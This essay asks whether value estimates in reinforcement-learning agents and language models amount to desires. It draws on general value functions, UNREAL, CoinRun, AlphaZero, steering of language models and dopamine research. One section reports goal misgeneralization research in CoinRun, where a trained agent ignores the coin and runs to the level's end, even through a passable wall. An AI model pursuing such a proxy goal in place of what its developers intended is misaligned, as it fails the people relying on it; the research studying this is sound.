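Value functions can predict signals other than reward. With the same learning rule, a robot can estimate how much light its sensors will pick up, how hot its motors will get or how many steps it will take to reach a wall. Many such estimates have no influence on the robot's movements, and predicting hot motors does not amount to wanting them. Any feature that the reward estimate shares with an estimate like this is therefore not enough to make the reward estimate a desire.

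### General value functions

A general value function (GVF) depends on a cumulant c, which is the signal it predicts, a policy π, and a discount γ that can vary from state to state. Its value in a state s is the expected discounted sum of the cumulant for an agent that starts in s and follows π:

v(s) = E[c₀ + γ(s₁)c₁ + γ(s₁)γ(s₂)c₂ + …].

E stands for the average over possible futures, c₀ is the cumulant on the first step, and s₁ and s₂ are the next states the agent reaches. If the cumulant is the reward r and the discount is the same in every state, the formula becomes

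v(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] = V(s),

which is the ordinary value function. TD learning works for any cumulant, with c in place of r in the TD error.

*Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) introduced general value functions (GVFs) and suggested reading the discount γ as the probability that the prediction continues. A discount of 0 in some state ends the predicted sum there, even though the agent carries on. In one example, a racer's spouse cares only about when the racer comes home for dinner, not when the race ends, so the spouse's prediction stops at a different point from the race.

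Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall three steps away. The cumulant is 1 on every step, and the discount is 1 until the robot's proximity sensor detects the wall, when it becomes 0. The value is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, the number of steps to the wall. Nothing in the calculation makes 3 better than 2. A person trying to avoid a crash would prefer a high number, while one trying to dock the robot at a charger would prefer a low one.

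Martha White's *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) separates the environment (the states, actions and transitions between states) from the task, which includes the reward and the discount. Two robots in the same office can have different tasks, such as reaching the kitchen and reaching the conference room. Under this scheme, a signal counts as reward because of the task someone has set, and the same signal can be an ordinary cumulant in another task.

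### Hundreds of predictions on one robot

Horde is a system that learns many GVFs at once, each with its own small learner. Sutton and colleagues present the estimates as knowledge. They count any estimate, whether of reward or of something else, as accurate to the extent that it matches the true GVF. That puts them close to the view that value estimates are beliefs. However, *When is a Prediction Knowledge?* (2019) points out that it is unclear how far such predictions count as knowledge. So an estimate that is not a desire is not necessarily a belief, and it may be too simple to be either.

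In one test, a wheeled robot learned to predict how long it would take to stop spinning. The researchers moved it from carpet to a stand that held its wheels in the air, and then to a wooden floor, and the prediction adapted each time. Horde could run thousands of learners in real time on laptop computers. *Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot* (Modayil, White and Sutton, 2011) describes a robot that predicted thousands of features of its situation, including all its sensor readings, over periods from 0.1 to 8 seconds.

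Those thousands of predictions concerned the way the robot was already behaving. *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (White, Modayil and Sutton, 2012) covers predictions about what would happen if the robot behaved differently. Combining 53 sensors, three discounts and five simple policies, such as always driving forward or always stopping, gave 795 predictions. The robot moved at random around a two-metre pen for 7.3 hours. An ordinary laptop took 45 milliseconds for each round of updates, well within the robot's 100-millisecond time step.

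To check the predictions, the researchers interrupted the random movement about every five seconds and made the robot follow one of the five policies. By the end, the predictions were, on average, better than always guessing the mean result. In a second experiment, the robot learned 1,000 predictions, each about a different randomly generated policy, with 85 milliseconds per round. The researchers couldn't test that many policies on the robot, so they estimated the errors from the learning data.

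During learning, the robot selected its actions by a random rule, and none of its value estimates affected that rule. If every value estimate were a desire, this robot would have had 795 desires, including one for motor heat and one for battery voltage, and would have acted on none of them.

### Prediction and control

A GVF can also estimate how much of a signal an agent would get by trying to maximize it. Sutton and colleagues distinguish prediction learners, which estimate the results of a given policy, from control learners, whose policy is to take whichever action has the highest estimate. A prediction learner might estimate how much light a robot's sensor will pick up if the robot drives forward. A control learner with the same cumulant estimates how much light each action would lead to if the robot then acted to get as much light as possible. They compare the knowledge in prediction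 learners to "declarative facts", and say that control learners can represent how to achieve goals.

A control learner can learn to maximise a signal without controlling the agent's behaviour. In one experiment, a robot spun at random for 100,000 steps while eight control learners each learned to maximise a different sensor reading. No reading was singled out as the robot's real reward. The researchers occasionally paused the learning and let one learner control the robot for 250 steps. All eight learned to perform close to the best possible level. One had the robot spin continuously to maximise wheel speed, while another had it turn and stop where a magnetic reading was highest.

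In another experiment, the robot wandered at random for about eight and a half hours in a pen with a bright light on one side. The researchers then trained a control learner for light on the recorded data, pointed the robot away from the lit side and let the learner control it. The robot typically turned at once and drove to the light.

The learner's estimates were the same just before and just after the handover, but they moved the robot only afterwards. This suggests that an agent can estimate how to maximise something without pursuing it. One could object that the learner was already disposed to seek light but unable to act, just as a paralysed person still wants things. But a paralysed person's desires continue to shape their plans, attention and feelings, whereas the learner's estimates affected nothing outside the learner before the handover. If a disposition to steer towards light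 once in charge is enough for desire, the robot in the spinning experiment had eight conflicting desires while it spun at random.

### The lamp

The tone example allows an exact comparison between reward and other cumulants. Suppose a lamp flashes when, and only when, the food comes. A second critic learns alongside the first, and its cumulant is 1 when the lamp flashes and 0 otherwise. Both critics start at 0, with a discount of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.5. After three trials, both estimate 0.45 for the tone and 0.875 for the wait. Eventually both reach 0.9 and 1.

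The reward critic and the lamp critic produce identical estimates on every trial, using the same learning rule and responding to the same evidence. But only the reward critic's TD error trains the actor. Deleting the lamp critic would not change the agent's learning or behaviour, so there is no reason to say that the agent wants the lamp to flash. If the reward estimate is a desire, that cannot be because of its numbers or the way the critic learned them, since the lamp estimate shares both.

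Predicting reward is not enough for desire either. A third critic could predict reward but train nothing. It would output the same numbers as the first critic, and they would also be about reward, yet deleting it would also make no difference. This answers the possible objection that the first two estimates differ in subject, since one is about reward and the other about flashes.

The argument doesn't settle whether the first critic's estimate is a desire, because that critic has a connection to the actor that the other two lack. How much the connection matters depends on the design. Moving the lamp to the end of the corridor that the agent enters when it leaves shows this. The food still comes only if the agent stays.

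| Where the lamp flashes | Reward estimate for staying, leaving | Lamp estimate for staying, leaving |
|---|---|---|
| With the food | 0.9, 0 | 0.9, 0 |
| At the end of the corridor | 0.9, 0 | 0, 0.9 |

Now suppose an engineer connects the lamp critic to the actor in place of the reward critic, and the actor still stays half the time. The lamp critic values the tone at 0.45, the wait at 0 and the corridor at 1. If the actor learns only from the next step's TD error, that error is 0.9 × 0 − 0.45 = −0.45 for staying and 0.9 × 1 − 0.45 = 0.45 for leaving. The actor therefore learns to leave, and it ends up where the lamp flashes instead of where the food is. The lamp critic still learns as before, but it now determines what the actor learns to do.

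If the actor instead learns from the whole return and uses the critic only as a baseline, the average update still favours staying, whichever critic the engineer connects. In that design, the reward critic's connection to the actor gives us little more reason to call it a desire than we have to call the lamp critic one.

The lamp argument therefore refutes the claim that every estimate of future reward is a desire, but that claim is only the simplest version of the view that the value function is what the agent wants. Byrnes can accept the argument, since he counts an estimate as a desire only if it affects which plan the agent chooses. The argument does not support the view that value estimates are always mere predictions, because two estimates of the same form can play different roles.

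### Separating what will happen from what it is worth

Some agents store their predictions about the world separately from the weights that make one outcome better than another. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, review the main method, called the successor representation. Its cumulant is 1 when the agent enters a particular state and 0 otherwise. The result, M(s, a, x), is the expected discounted number of visits to state x after the agent takes action a in state s. The agent gets its action values by multiplying these visits by the reward R(x) in each state and adding them up:

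Q(s, a) = Σₓ M(s, a, x) R(x).

In the tone example, suppose staying leads to the wait and then the food, while leaving leads to the corridor and then the lamp. Each destination is two steps away, so M is 0.9 for the food if the agent stays and 0.9 for the lamp if it leaves. If food has a weight of 1 and everything else has a weight of 0, staying is worth 0.9 and leaving 0. If someone then changes the weights to 0.2 for food and 1 for the lamp, staying is worth 0.18 and leaving 0.9, so the agent switches to leaving without any new experience. An agent that stored only the old Q estimates would have to learn new ones.

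The predictions are the same before and after the change, but the choice reverses. M looks like a set of beliefs and R like a set of desires. An ordinary Q estimate combines the two into one number, much as the desirability of a picnic combines the chance of rain with the dislike of getting wet. A related method, successor features, predicts features such as milk or a fork instead of individual states, and Carvalho and colleagues describe its weights as preferences for the current task. An agent that has learned what follows from opening a fridge and from opening a drawer can use the same predictions to look for milk on one task and a fork on the next.

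The separation is imperfect because M depends on a policy, which the agent may have learned under its old weights. After the weights change, the new values are a good first guess but not necessarily the best the agent could achieve. A more serious difficulty for the philosophical reading is that agents often have to learn the weights too. A common method fits the weighted sum of features to the reward the agent received. Weights learned this way are predictions of immediate reward, so the question of whether they are beliefs or desires arises for them just as it does for the value function. The successor representation isolates the part of the estimate that changes what the agent pursues, but it does not prove that this part is a desire.

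### Predictions wired to fixed responses

The lamp critic does not affect behaviour, but a prediction can affect behaviour without being an estimate of what is worth getting. In *The Frost Hollow Experiments*, Pilarski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) describe an arrangement called Pavlovian control, for which they cite 2014 work by Joseph Modayil and Richard Sutton. A fixed rule produces one action when the prediction of some event rises above a threshold, and another action otherwise. Learning changes the prediction, and therefore the timing of the response, but not the response itself.

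Pavlov's dog is the standard case. Suppose it salivates whenever its estimate of coming food exceeds 0.4. In the tone example, the estimate for the tone is 0.225 after two trials, so the dog does not salivate at the tone. After three trials the estimate is 0.45, and on the fourth trial the dog salivates as soon as the tone sounds. Lowering the estimate to 0.3 would stop the salivation.

The dog's estimate of food passes the run-time test, since editing it changes the dog's behavior immediately. But salivating does not bring the food; it only prepares the dog to swallow it. Similarly, an animal can learn to blink just before a puff of air reaches its eye. A higher estimate of the puff makes the animal blink, although it presumably does not want the puff. These Pavlovian responses do not depend on comparing options. By contrast, raising MuZero's value for a position makes the program more likely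 to head there.

In the Frost Hollow experiments, one learner predicted a recurring hazard and turned its prediction into a signal of 0 or 1. A second agent, either a program or a person in virtual reality, used the signal as a warning while trying to collect reward and avoid the hazard. Pilarski and colleagues tried different kinds of prediction. In one, the estimate rises as the hazard approaches, and the signal switches on above a threshold. In another, the estimate counts down, and the signal switches on below a threshold. A high number can therefore mean danger or safety, depending on the designers' convention.

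In *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006) argue that Pavlovian responses can work against an animal's goals. For example, a bird might automatically approach a light that predicts food, in a cage where approaching the light cancels the food. If the bird approached because it wanted food, it should stop once it learned the consequences, but it may continue if the approach is a fixed response to a prediction.

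Desire may still be involved in such cases. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) describes the animal response as partly learned and partly produced by a hard-wired motivational system that reacts immediately to hunger and thirst. If a full dog salivates less at the same tone, something besides the prediction of food affects its response. That fits Byrnes's account of how hunger changes the weight of a predicted meal. A robot with only a prediction and a threshold has no such motivational system.

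### Maximising pixel change without acting on it

UNREAL, a game-playing agent, learned action values for goals that it never acted on. In *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016) built it by adding three auxiliary training tasks to an ordinary actor and critic that shared most of a network.

The first was pixel control. The researchers divided the central part of the agent's view into a 20 by 20 grid and used the change in each cell's pixels between consecutive frames as a separate cumulant. For each cell, the network learned Q-values for the policy that would change that cell as much as possible. With 400 cells and 17 possible actions in the 3D game Labyrinth, the network estimated 6,800 action values at every moment.

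Jaderberg and colleagues explain the idea with a baby that tries to see as much red as possible. The baby must learn to pull red objects closer, move towards them and cry until its parents bring one. These skills are also useful for other goals. Similarly, an agent that knows how to change what it sees has learned a good deal about moving through a maze.

The second task was reward prediction, in which the network used three recent frames to predict whether the next reward would be positive, negative or zero. Rewards were rare, so the researchers selected training examples so that half led to a reward. This made the predictor greatly overestimate how often rewards occur, but that did not matter because they used it only to shape the network's features. The third task, value replay, trained the critic further on recent experience.

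The acting policy followed none of the 400 pixel-control policies. Labyrinth's walls and floors shimmer and pulse, so an agent that followed them might have spent its time looking at whichever wall changed most. UNREAL instead got better at collecting reward. Across 13 Labyrinth levels, it averaged 87% of an expert human's score, compared with 54% for the same agent without the auxiliary tasks, and it reached the simpler agent's best score about ten times faster. On 57 Atari games, it averaged 880% of the human score, with a median of 250%. These were record results at the time.

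Pixel control is a stronger example than the lamp because its estimates are about maximising a signal, so they look more like goals. The reward predictor is a real counterpart of the spare reward critic in the lamp argument, since it predicts reward but doesn't choose actions or give the actor a baseline. But deleting either task before training would have changed the resulting agent.

### Influence through shared features

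Auxiliary tasks change behaviour because they train parts of the network that the actor also uses. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual training objective as

L = L_RL + βL_aux,

where L_RL is the loss for the main task, L_aux is the loss for the auxiliary task, and β sets how much the auxiliary task counts. The parts of the network that output the auxiliary predictions serve only in training and do not affect the agent's choices afterwards. The features they helped to train remain.

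Suppose the main task would raise a shared weight by 0.2 and the auxiliary task, before scaling by β, would lower it by 0.5. With β = 0.1, the combined change is 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15, so the weight still rises. With β = 1, the change is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the weight falls. An auxiliary task can therefore help or harm the main one even if the agent never pursues the auxiliary cumulant.

In UNREAL's tests on three maze levels, learning to control pixel changes worked better than predicting the next change, which worked better than reconstructing the image. Reconstruction sped up early learning but led to lower final scores than using no auxiliary task. Jaderberg and colleagues suspected that it made the network focus on irrelevant parts of the image. Researchers still cannot fully explain when auxiliary tasks help. In *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning*, Milanesio, Ingrosso and Osella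 (2026) call the mechanisms poorly understood and derive a formula for the benefit in simple linear networks, which depends on how closely the tasks are related and how noisy their training data are.

This kind of influence does not make an auxiliary estimate a desire. Training on pixel change made UNREAL better at finding apples. If the training had given it a desire for pixel change, it should have become better at finding pixel change, at least when the two goals conflicted. A reward critic that shares a network with the actor has the same indirect influence. If the lamp critic also shared that network and started with the same weights, its errors would change the shared features in exactly the same direction as the reward critic's. So sharing features with the actor cannot distinguish the reward critic from the lamp critic.

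In some later systems, the agent chooses what to predict. *Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading* (2026) describes agents that adjust their own GVFs so that learning them produces features useful for the main objective. In *Towards model-free RL algorithms that scale well with unstructured data* (2023), Modayil and Abbas built an agent that constructs GVFs relevant to its reward, learns to estimate them and uses the estimates as inputs when choosing actions. On their test problems, the experience it needed grew only in proportion to the number of inputs, although the number of possible situations grew exponentially. These predictions affect action at run time, and the agent chose them because they help it get reward. They still function as information, because whether a high estimate makes an action more or less attractive depends on what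 the agent has learned about how that signal relates to reward.

An auxiliary prediction can also be switched from training the main network to informing the agent's actions. In *Wiring Matters*, An, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to imitate demonstrations, without any reward. As an auxiliary task, part of the network predicted where the gripper would next touch something. When errors on this task could alter the main network, the success rate fell from 93.1% to 85.5% because the robot became worse at following instructions. The researchers then blocked those errors from the main network and fed the predictor's internal features to the part that controls movement. With the best version of this connection, success rose to 96.2%.

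An and colleagues also set those features to zero while the trained robot was working, to no great effect if the connection had started training at zero strength. In that case the robot hardly used the prediction at run time, and the small benefit of the auxiliary task remained, but if the connection had started with random strengths, the robot had learned to depend on it.

The second robot's prediction resembles an intention more than the lamp critic's estimate does, because it guides the robot's movements and concerns the place the gripper is about to touch. Zeroing the prediction shows that the robot needs it, but the robot also needs its camera image, which is not a desire. A more informative experiment would be to shift the predicted point of contact from one mug to another and see whether the gripper follows.

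## What agents do when policy and value estimate disagree

During training, an actor usually pursues the outcomes its critic rates highly, so the agent's behaviour does not show whether the critic's estimate guides it. The video game CoinRun made it possible to study cases where the actor pursues something else. The agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin, which ends the episode.

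In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) used PPO to train an agent on 100,000 levels in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Trying to reach the coin, trying to reach the wall and going as far right as possible therefore all led the agent to the same place. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

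In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in their own agent. It got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, while a program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding hazards.

### The critic and the coin

Langosco's team compared the critic's output on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The output was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

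The team also calculated which pixels most influenced the critic's output. The end wall mattered at least as much as the coin. These maps were hard to interpret, and on their own they could not rule out that the coin had some effect. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) later found signs that the internal state of PPO agents in CoinRun did not represent the coin at all. If so, neither an actor nor a critic that relied on that state could have responded to the coin.

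### Through the wall

To test whether the actor and the critic had learned the same wrong goal, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just left of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. An actor that sought the states its critic scored highest would have stopped there, or come back after passing through. Instead, the agent kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it got there.

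"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" concludes that the critic favoured the wall while the actor favoured moving right, which made the actor's goal "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". The two differed even though they shared most of a network and learned from the same episodes.

During training, the critic had also supplied part of the credit each action received, in addition to serving as a baseline. The researchers used a discount factor of 0.999 and a λ of 0.95, so each step of delay multiplied a reward's direct contribution to an action's credit by about 0.949. For an action 35 steps before the coin, roughly the length of the run to the wall in a typical episode, the direct contribution was 0.949³⁵, or about 16% of the coin's reward. The rest of the credit came through the critic's estimates of the states in between.

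A critic that assigned high value to the wall could still help train an actor that runs past it, because in training, moving right led both to higher estimates and to the coin. The episode ended at the coin, so the agent never saw the far side of the wall. No update could therefore have taught the actor to stop, and the critic's estimates for the far side were extrapolations to unfamiliar images.

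Actors and critics also need different information. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) give the example of an agent inspecting parts on an assembly line. It only has to know whether the current part is defective to act well, but it also has to know how many parts are left to predict its total reward. When they gave the actor and the critic separate networks, the critic's features became more specific to the training levels and the actor's became less so.

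### What the four views predict

The result only weakly supports the view that a critic merely predicts reward. On this view, the critic made a false prediction at the wall, and the actor did not use that prediction to choose its actions. But an agent that stopped at the wall would also be consistent with this view, since the actor and critic can favour the same place without one guiding the other.

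The view that an agent's desires are in its value function implies that this agent should have stayed by the wall at least some of the time. It never did, which refutes the simple version of the view, on which any critic holds its agent's desires. The result does not refute Byrnes's version, which covers only estimates that affect the agent's choice of plan. On that version, any desires this agent had would have to be in the actor.

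The view that an estimate's role depends on how it influences action correctly predicts the result. But anyone who had read the program could have made the same prediction, because changing the output of such a critic cannot change the current action, as the comparison of designs showed. The program's design did not show that the actor and the critic would learn to favour different places.

The view that only the whole system pursues reward and the result about merging an actor and a critic into one agent both apply while training continues. Langosco's team tested a frozen agent, so the relevant evidence comes from another experiment, where the team trained new agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Random placement in just 2% of levels made the agents much less likely to miss the coin and run to the end. Training therefore responded to where the reward was, as it should if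 the view is correct.

The stronger claim, that a policy cannot want anything on its own, is harder to defend if behaviour is the test. Langosco and colleagues propose testing whether the pursuit of some reward explains an agent's path better than a fixed rule for reacting to whatever is in front of it. They tried this in a small grid world, on paths they had constructed to lead to the goal's old location after the goal had moved. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent pursuing a goal had produced them. In contrast, a frozen policy generally does not count as an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition.

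This agent's critic is best described as a predictor that helped train the actor. It remains unclear whether the actor had a goal of going right or only a habit of pressing right, because either would take it through the wall.

### Agents that search

Someone who regards value estimates as desires can correctly reply that the CoinRun test provides no evidence about agents that use their estimates to choose. For example, if a critic scored the spot before the wall at 0.9 and the far side at 0.7, an agent that always went to the higher-scoring spot would stay by the wall.

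Agents such as MuZero also use a policy to decide which moves to examine during search, and the value estimate affects their choice of move more when the search is longer. Suppose the policy gives moving right a probability of 95% and staying 5%, the scores remain at 0.7 for moving right and 0.9 for staying, and the search uses the rule that Liu and colleagues applied to text, with c = 1. In a search of 50 simulations, the agent examines moving right in about 30, so it goes through the wall. In a search of 800, it examines staying in about 670, so it stops.

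Policies and value estimates do disagree in trained search agents. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) checked AlphaZero's value estimates against the true value of every legal position. Many of the estimates were badly wrong even though the program played optimally. In many positions, the policy picked a winning move while the value estimate predicted a loss.

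*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) measures such disagreement by comparing the policy's move probabilities, π_p, with those of a second policy derived from the value estimates, π_v:

D = Σₐ π_p(a) log(π_p(a)/π_v(a)).

The result is 0 if the two agree exactly. If the policy splits two moves 90 to 10 and the value estimates split them evenly, it is about 0.37 (using natural logarithms). In the same work, AlphaZero's policy network played suboptimally without search. Good play therefore depended on more than the policy, but it did not require every value estimate to be right, because a search can sometimes reach the end of the game, where the actual result replaces the estimate.

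So the passable-wall result does not apply to agents that search. But the value estimate is only one influence on what such an agent chooses, and calling it "what the agent wants" leaves out the policy's influence.

### Reading and editing a CoinRun network

Two years before the passable-wall experiment, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (*Understanding RL Vision*, 2020) examined a network trained on a slightly different version of CoinRun. The network had one output for the value estimate and nine for the policy, all computed from the same layers. They found features that detected particular objects and traced how each one affected the value estimate. Coins usually raised the estimate, while enemies and buzzsaws usually lowered it.

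This seems to conflict with a critic that does not respond to the coin. But coins and long walls both appeared at the end of every level, and Hilton's team warned that such correlations make the tracing ambiguous. If the estimate should rise by 2% when the end comes into view, the network could get the same total by adding 1% for each, or by adding 3% for the coin and subtracting 1% for the wall. Measuring how much each contributes requires levels in which the coin and the wall appear separately.

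The network's mistakes sometimes changed the value estimate without any intervention. Once, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background registered as a coin, and the estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98%. Another time, the crouching agent registered as a buzzsaw, and the estimate fell from 94% to 85%. Neither error affected the agent's behaviour. This is expected if the actor does not use the value output, but each error lasted only one time step, which may have been too short to affect behaviour even if it does.

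The team then edited the network's weights by hand to remove its response to one feature at a time. They tested each version on 10,000 levels.

| Network | Levels failed by hitting a buzzsaw | Levels failed by hitting a left-moving enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% |

The edits were precise but incomplete. With the network unedited and the buzzsaws invisible, the agent hit a buzzsaw in 32.20% of levels, more often than it did with the edited network, so the edited network must have had other ways of detecting them.

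The edits removed information that both the policy and value outputs used, so the agent may have hit more buzzsaws because its policy could no longer detect them. The increase in collisions therefore does not show that the agent avoids buzzsaws because they lower its value estimate.

### Decoding and steering

Even if the critic's output does not guide an actor, the actor might contain a value estimate of its own. Researchers look for such estimates with a probe, a small model trained to predict a quantity from a network's internal activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Researchers can test whether the network uses it by steering, which means changing the activations as the network runs, and watching how it behaves.

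Garcin and colleagues found that when the actor had its own network, its features carried 37% more information about the value of a state than features shared with a critic. This does not show that the actor computes value or chooses actions by it, because information about where obstacles are, for example, helps both to predict reward and to avoid the obstacles.

The best direction for reading a property can also be a poor one for changing behaviour. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) compares pushing a model's activations along a probe's direction with pushing them along the difference between two groups' average activations. With side effects held equal, the probe's relative effect on behaviour is approximately

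relative strength of the push × cosine of the angle between the directions.

The cosines were between 0.25 and 0.46, and the push along the probe's direction could be 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong. With a cosine of 0.4 and a push 1.4 times as strong, steering along the probe's direction would have only 0.56 times the effect. A weak response to steering along a probe is therefore not good evidence that the network doesn't use the property.

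The Sokoban network shows a similar difference for plans. Taufeeque and colleagues report that editing the network with a probe for the agent's future movements changed the action as intended only 20.7% of the time. Editing the channels that represent the next action worked at least 98.9% of the time, but those channels are so close to the output that this result does little to explain why the network chose the action.

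### Estimates of success in language models

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained probes to predict from a language model's activations whether it would answer a problem correctly. The probes needed fewer than 1% of the units in a layer. The researchers call these units "value neurons". Setting the top 1% to zero in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model cut its score on a mathematics test from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Zeroing the same number of random units hardly changed the score. Zeroing the value neurons had little effect on factual recall in the one layer where the researchers tested it.

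This shows that the units matter for reasoning, but not that the model uses an estimate of success to reason, since the same units may carry other information used in the calculation. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and note that the units may overlap with those that have unusually large activations. A stronger test would be to raise the estimate for one line of reasoning and check whether the model becomes more likely to pursue it.

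They also trained a probe for changes in the chance of success and used it to pick the best of four candidate continuations at each paragraph. Accuracy averaged 72.3% across three models, compared with 66.1% for picking at random. The estimate affected the answers because the researchers had built a procedure that acted on it, similar to what Liu and colleagues had done with a discarded critic.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024), Demircan, Saanum and colleagues had Llama 3 70B play a simple game in which two left-or-right choices led to a reward. The model improved over successive rounds without changes to its weights. One internal feature correlated with the temporal difference (TD) error (r = 0.58). Switching it off made the model play worse and less like a Q-learning agent, so the feature affects how the model uses past rewards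 to choose. But similar features appeared when the model predicted the next step of a random walk with no rewards, so a signal like the TD error is not enough to show that a model is pursuing anything.

Steering can also change how well a model works without changing its goal. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) found a direction that represents a problem's difficulty. Steering a small mathematics model towards "easier" made its answers shorter and more accurate, and steering it towards "harder" had the opposite effect. Presumably the model was trying to solve the problem in both cases.

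*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing whether an estimate affects a choice. The models in the study could answer a multiple-choice question or abstain. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the model's confidence in its answer is the expected value of answering. Steering Gemma 3 27B from low to high confidence cut its abstention rate from 66.5% to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%, so the model answered more often without having become better at the questions.

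The steering direction came from comparing questions where the model strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining with questions where that preference was slight, so it may encode a tendency to answer as well as confidence. The paper's statistical analysis attributes 67.1% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26.2% to a change in the rule for when to abstain. But the measure of confidence includes the probability of abstaining, which is nearly the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

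Another of their experiments avoids this problem, though it involved no steering. They measured GPT-4o's confidence first, then gave it the option to abstain. A 0.1 rise in confidence went with a drop of about 12 percentage points in the chance of abstaining. They also told models to abstain below various confidence thresholds, and both confidence and the threshold affected whether the models abstained. A model that is 70% confident should answer if the threshold is 50% and abstain if it is 90%. A confidence estimate whose effect depends on instructions works more like a belief than a desire.

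*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes a better candidate for a desire. Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B repeatedly chose between two tasks, and the researchers used these choices to give each task a utility score. They then trained a probe to find a direction in the activations that predicted the scores. The paper reports that this direction tracked changes in how the model evaluated a task, and that steering along it changed the model's choices. Because the probe learned from choices, it may have picked up a tendency to choose certain tasks instead of an evaluation that causes the choice. If it did find a desire, the desire was for particular tasks, since the scores came from the model's choices and not from any reward.

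## Whether dopamine teaches or motivates

Several claims about value estimates rely on evidence about the brain. Haas cites dopamine as evidence that minds evaluate, and Herd and Byrnes base their accounts of desire partly on how brains learn from reward. Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons release to influence others. Most of the neurons discussed here are in two neighbouring parts of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. Neuroscientists agree that these neurons are heavily involved in reward, but disagree about whether dopamine teaches animals what to expect, makes them want things, or does both.

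If dopamine only teaches, it resembles the signal that corrects a critic during training. If it also motivates, then something close to a machine-learning quantity functions as a desire in the brain, and it may seem more natural to call a critic's estimate a desire too.

### From the juice to the light

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) drew on recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. In one task, a small light came on and the monkey had to touch a lever to get a drop of fruit juice. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light, and the neurons fired at the light but no longer at the juice. If the juice then did not come, firing dropped below its usual rate when the juice was due, more than a second after the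 light, even though nothing in between marked the time.

The TD error changes in the same way. In the tone example, the estimates settle at 0.9 for the tone and 1 for the wait. If tones come at unpredictable times, the estimate for the moment before a tone stays close to 0, and the TD error when a tone sounds is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0 = 0.81.

| Situation | TD error when the tone sounds | TD error when food is due | Firing in the monkeys |
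|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 0 | 1 | Burst after the juice |
| After training | 0.81 | 0 | Burst at the light, none at the juice |
| After training, food withheld | 0.81 | −1 | Burst at the light, dip when the juice was due |

A neuron cannot fire at a negative rate, so Schultz and colleagues modeled the firing rate as the TD error plus a baseline, so that a negative error appears as a dip below that baseline. When the juice came half a second early or late, the neurons responded to it again, but they dipped at the usual time only if the juice was late. The model reproduces this by treating each moment after the light as a separate state with its own weight. Schultz and colleagues admitted that almost nothing was known about how a brain might do that.

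Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, call the resemblance probably one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience. But not every dopamine neuron shows it. In the monkeys, 55% to 80% of the neurons responded to rewards and cues in this way. In *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus*, a study of rats, 13 of 44 neurons responded significantly to unexpected reward and 7 to its omission.

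### The error is not the estimate

In these recordings, dopamine matches the TD error, δ, and not the value estimate, V. The two differ most clearly during the wait after training, when V is 1 but δ is 0 because nothing unexpected happens. A neuron that carried V would keep firing until the food came, but the monkeys' neurons fired briefly at the light and then returned to their usual rate.

At the cue, the prediction error and the value estimate are hard to tell apart, because the error of 0.81 is the estimate of 0.9 discounted by one step. *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales* reports that dopamine release at a cue in monkeys reflected both the size of the coming reward and the prediction error. We would expect both even if dopamine carried only the error.

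The signal also carries little information about which reward is coming. Dopamine neurons respond in much the same way to a morsel of apple and a drop of juice. Schultz and colleagues point out that an animal with only this signal to guide it might learn to approach food when it is thirsty. Since a desire is normally for something in particular, a dopamine burst that does not distinguish apple from juice is at most one part of a desire.

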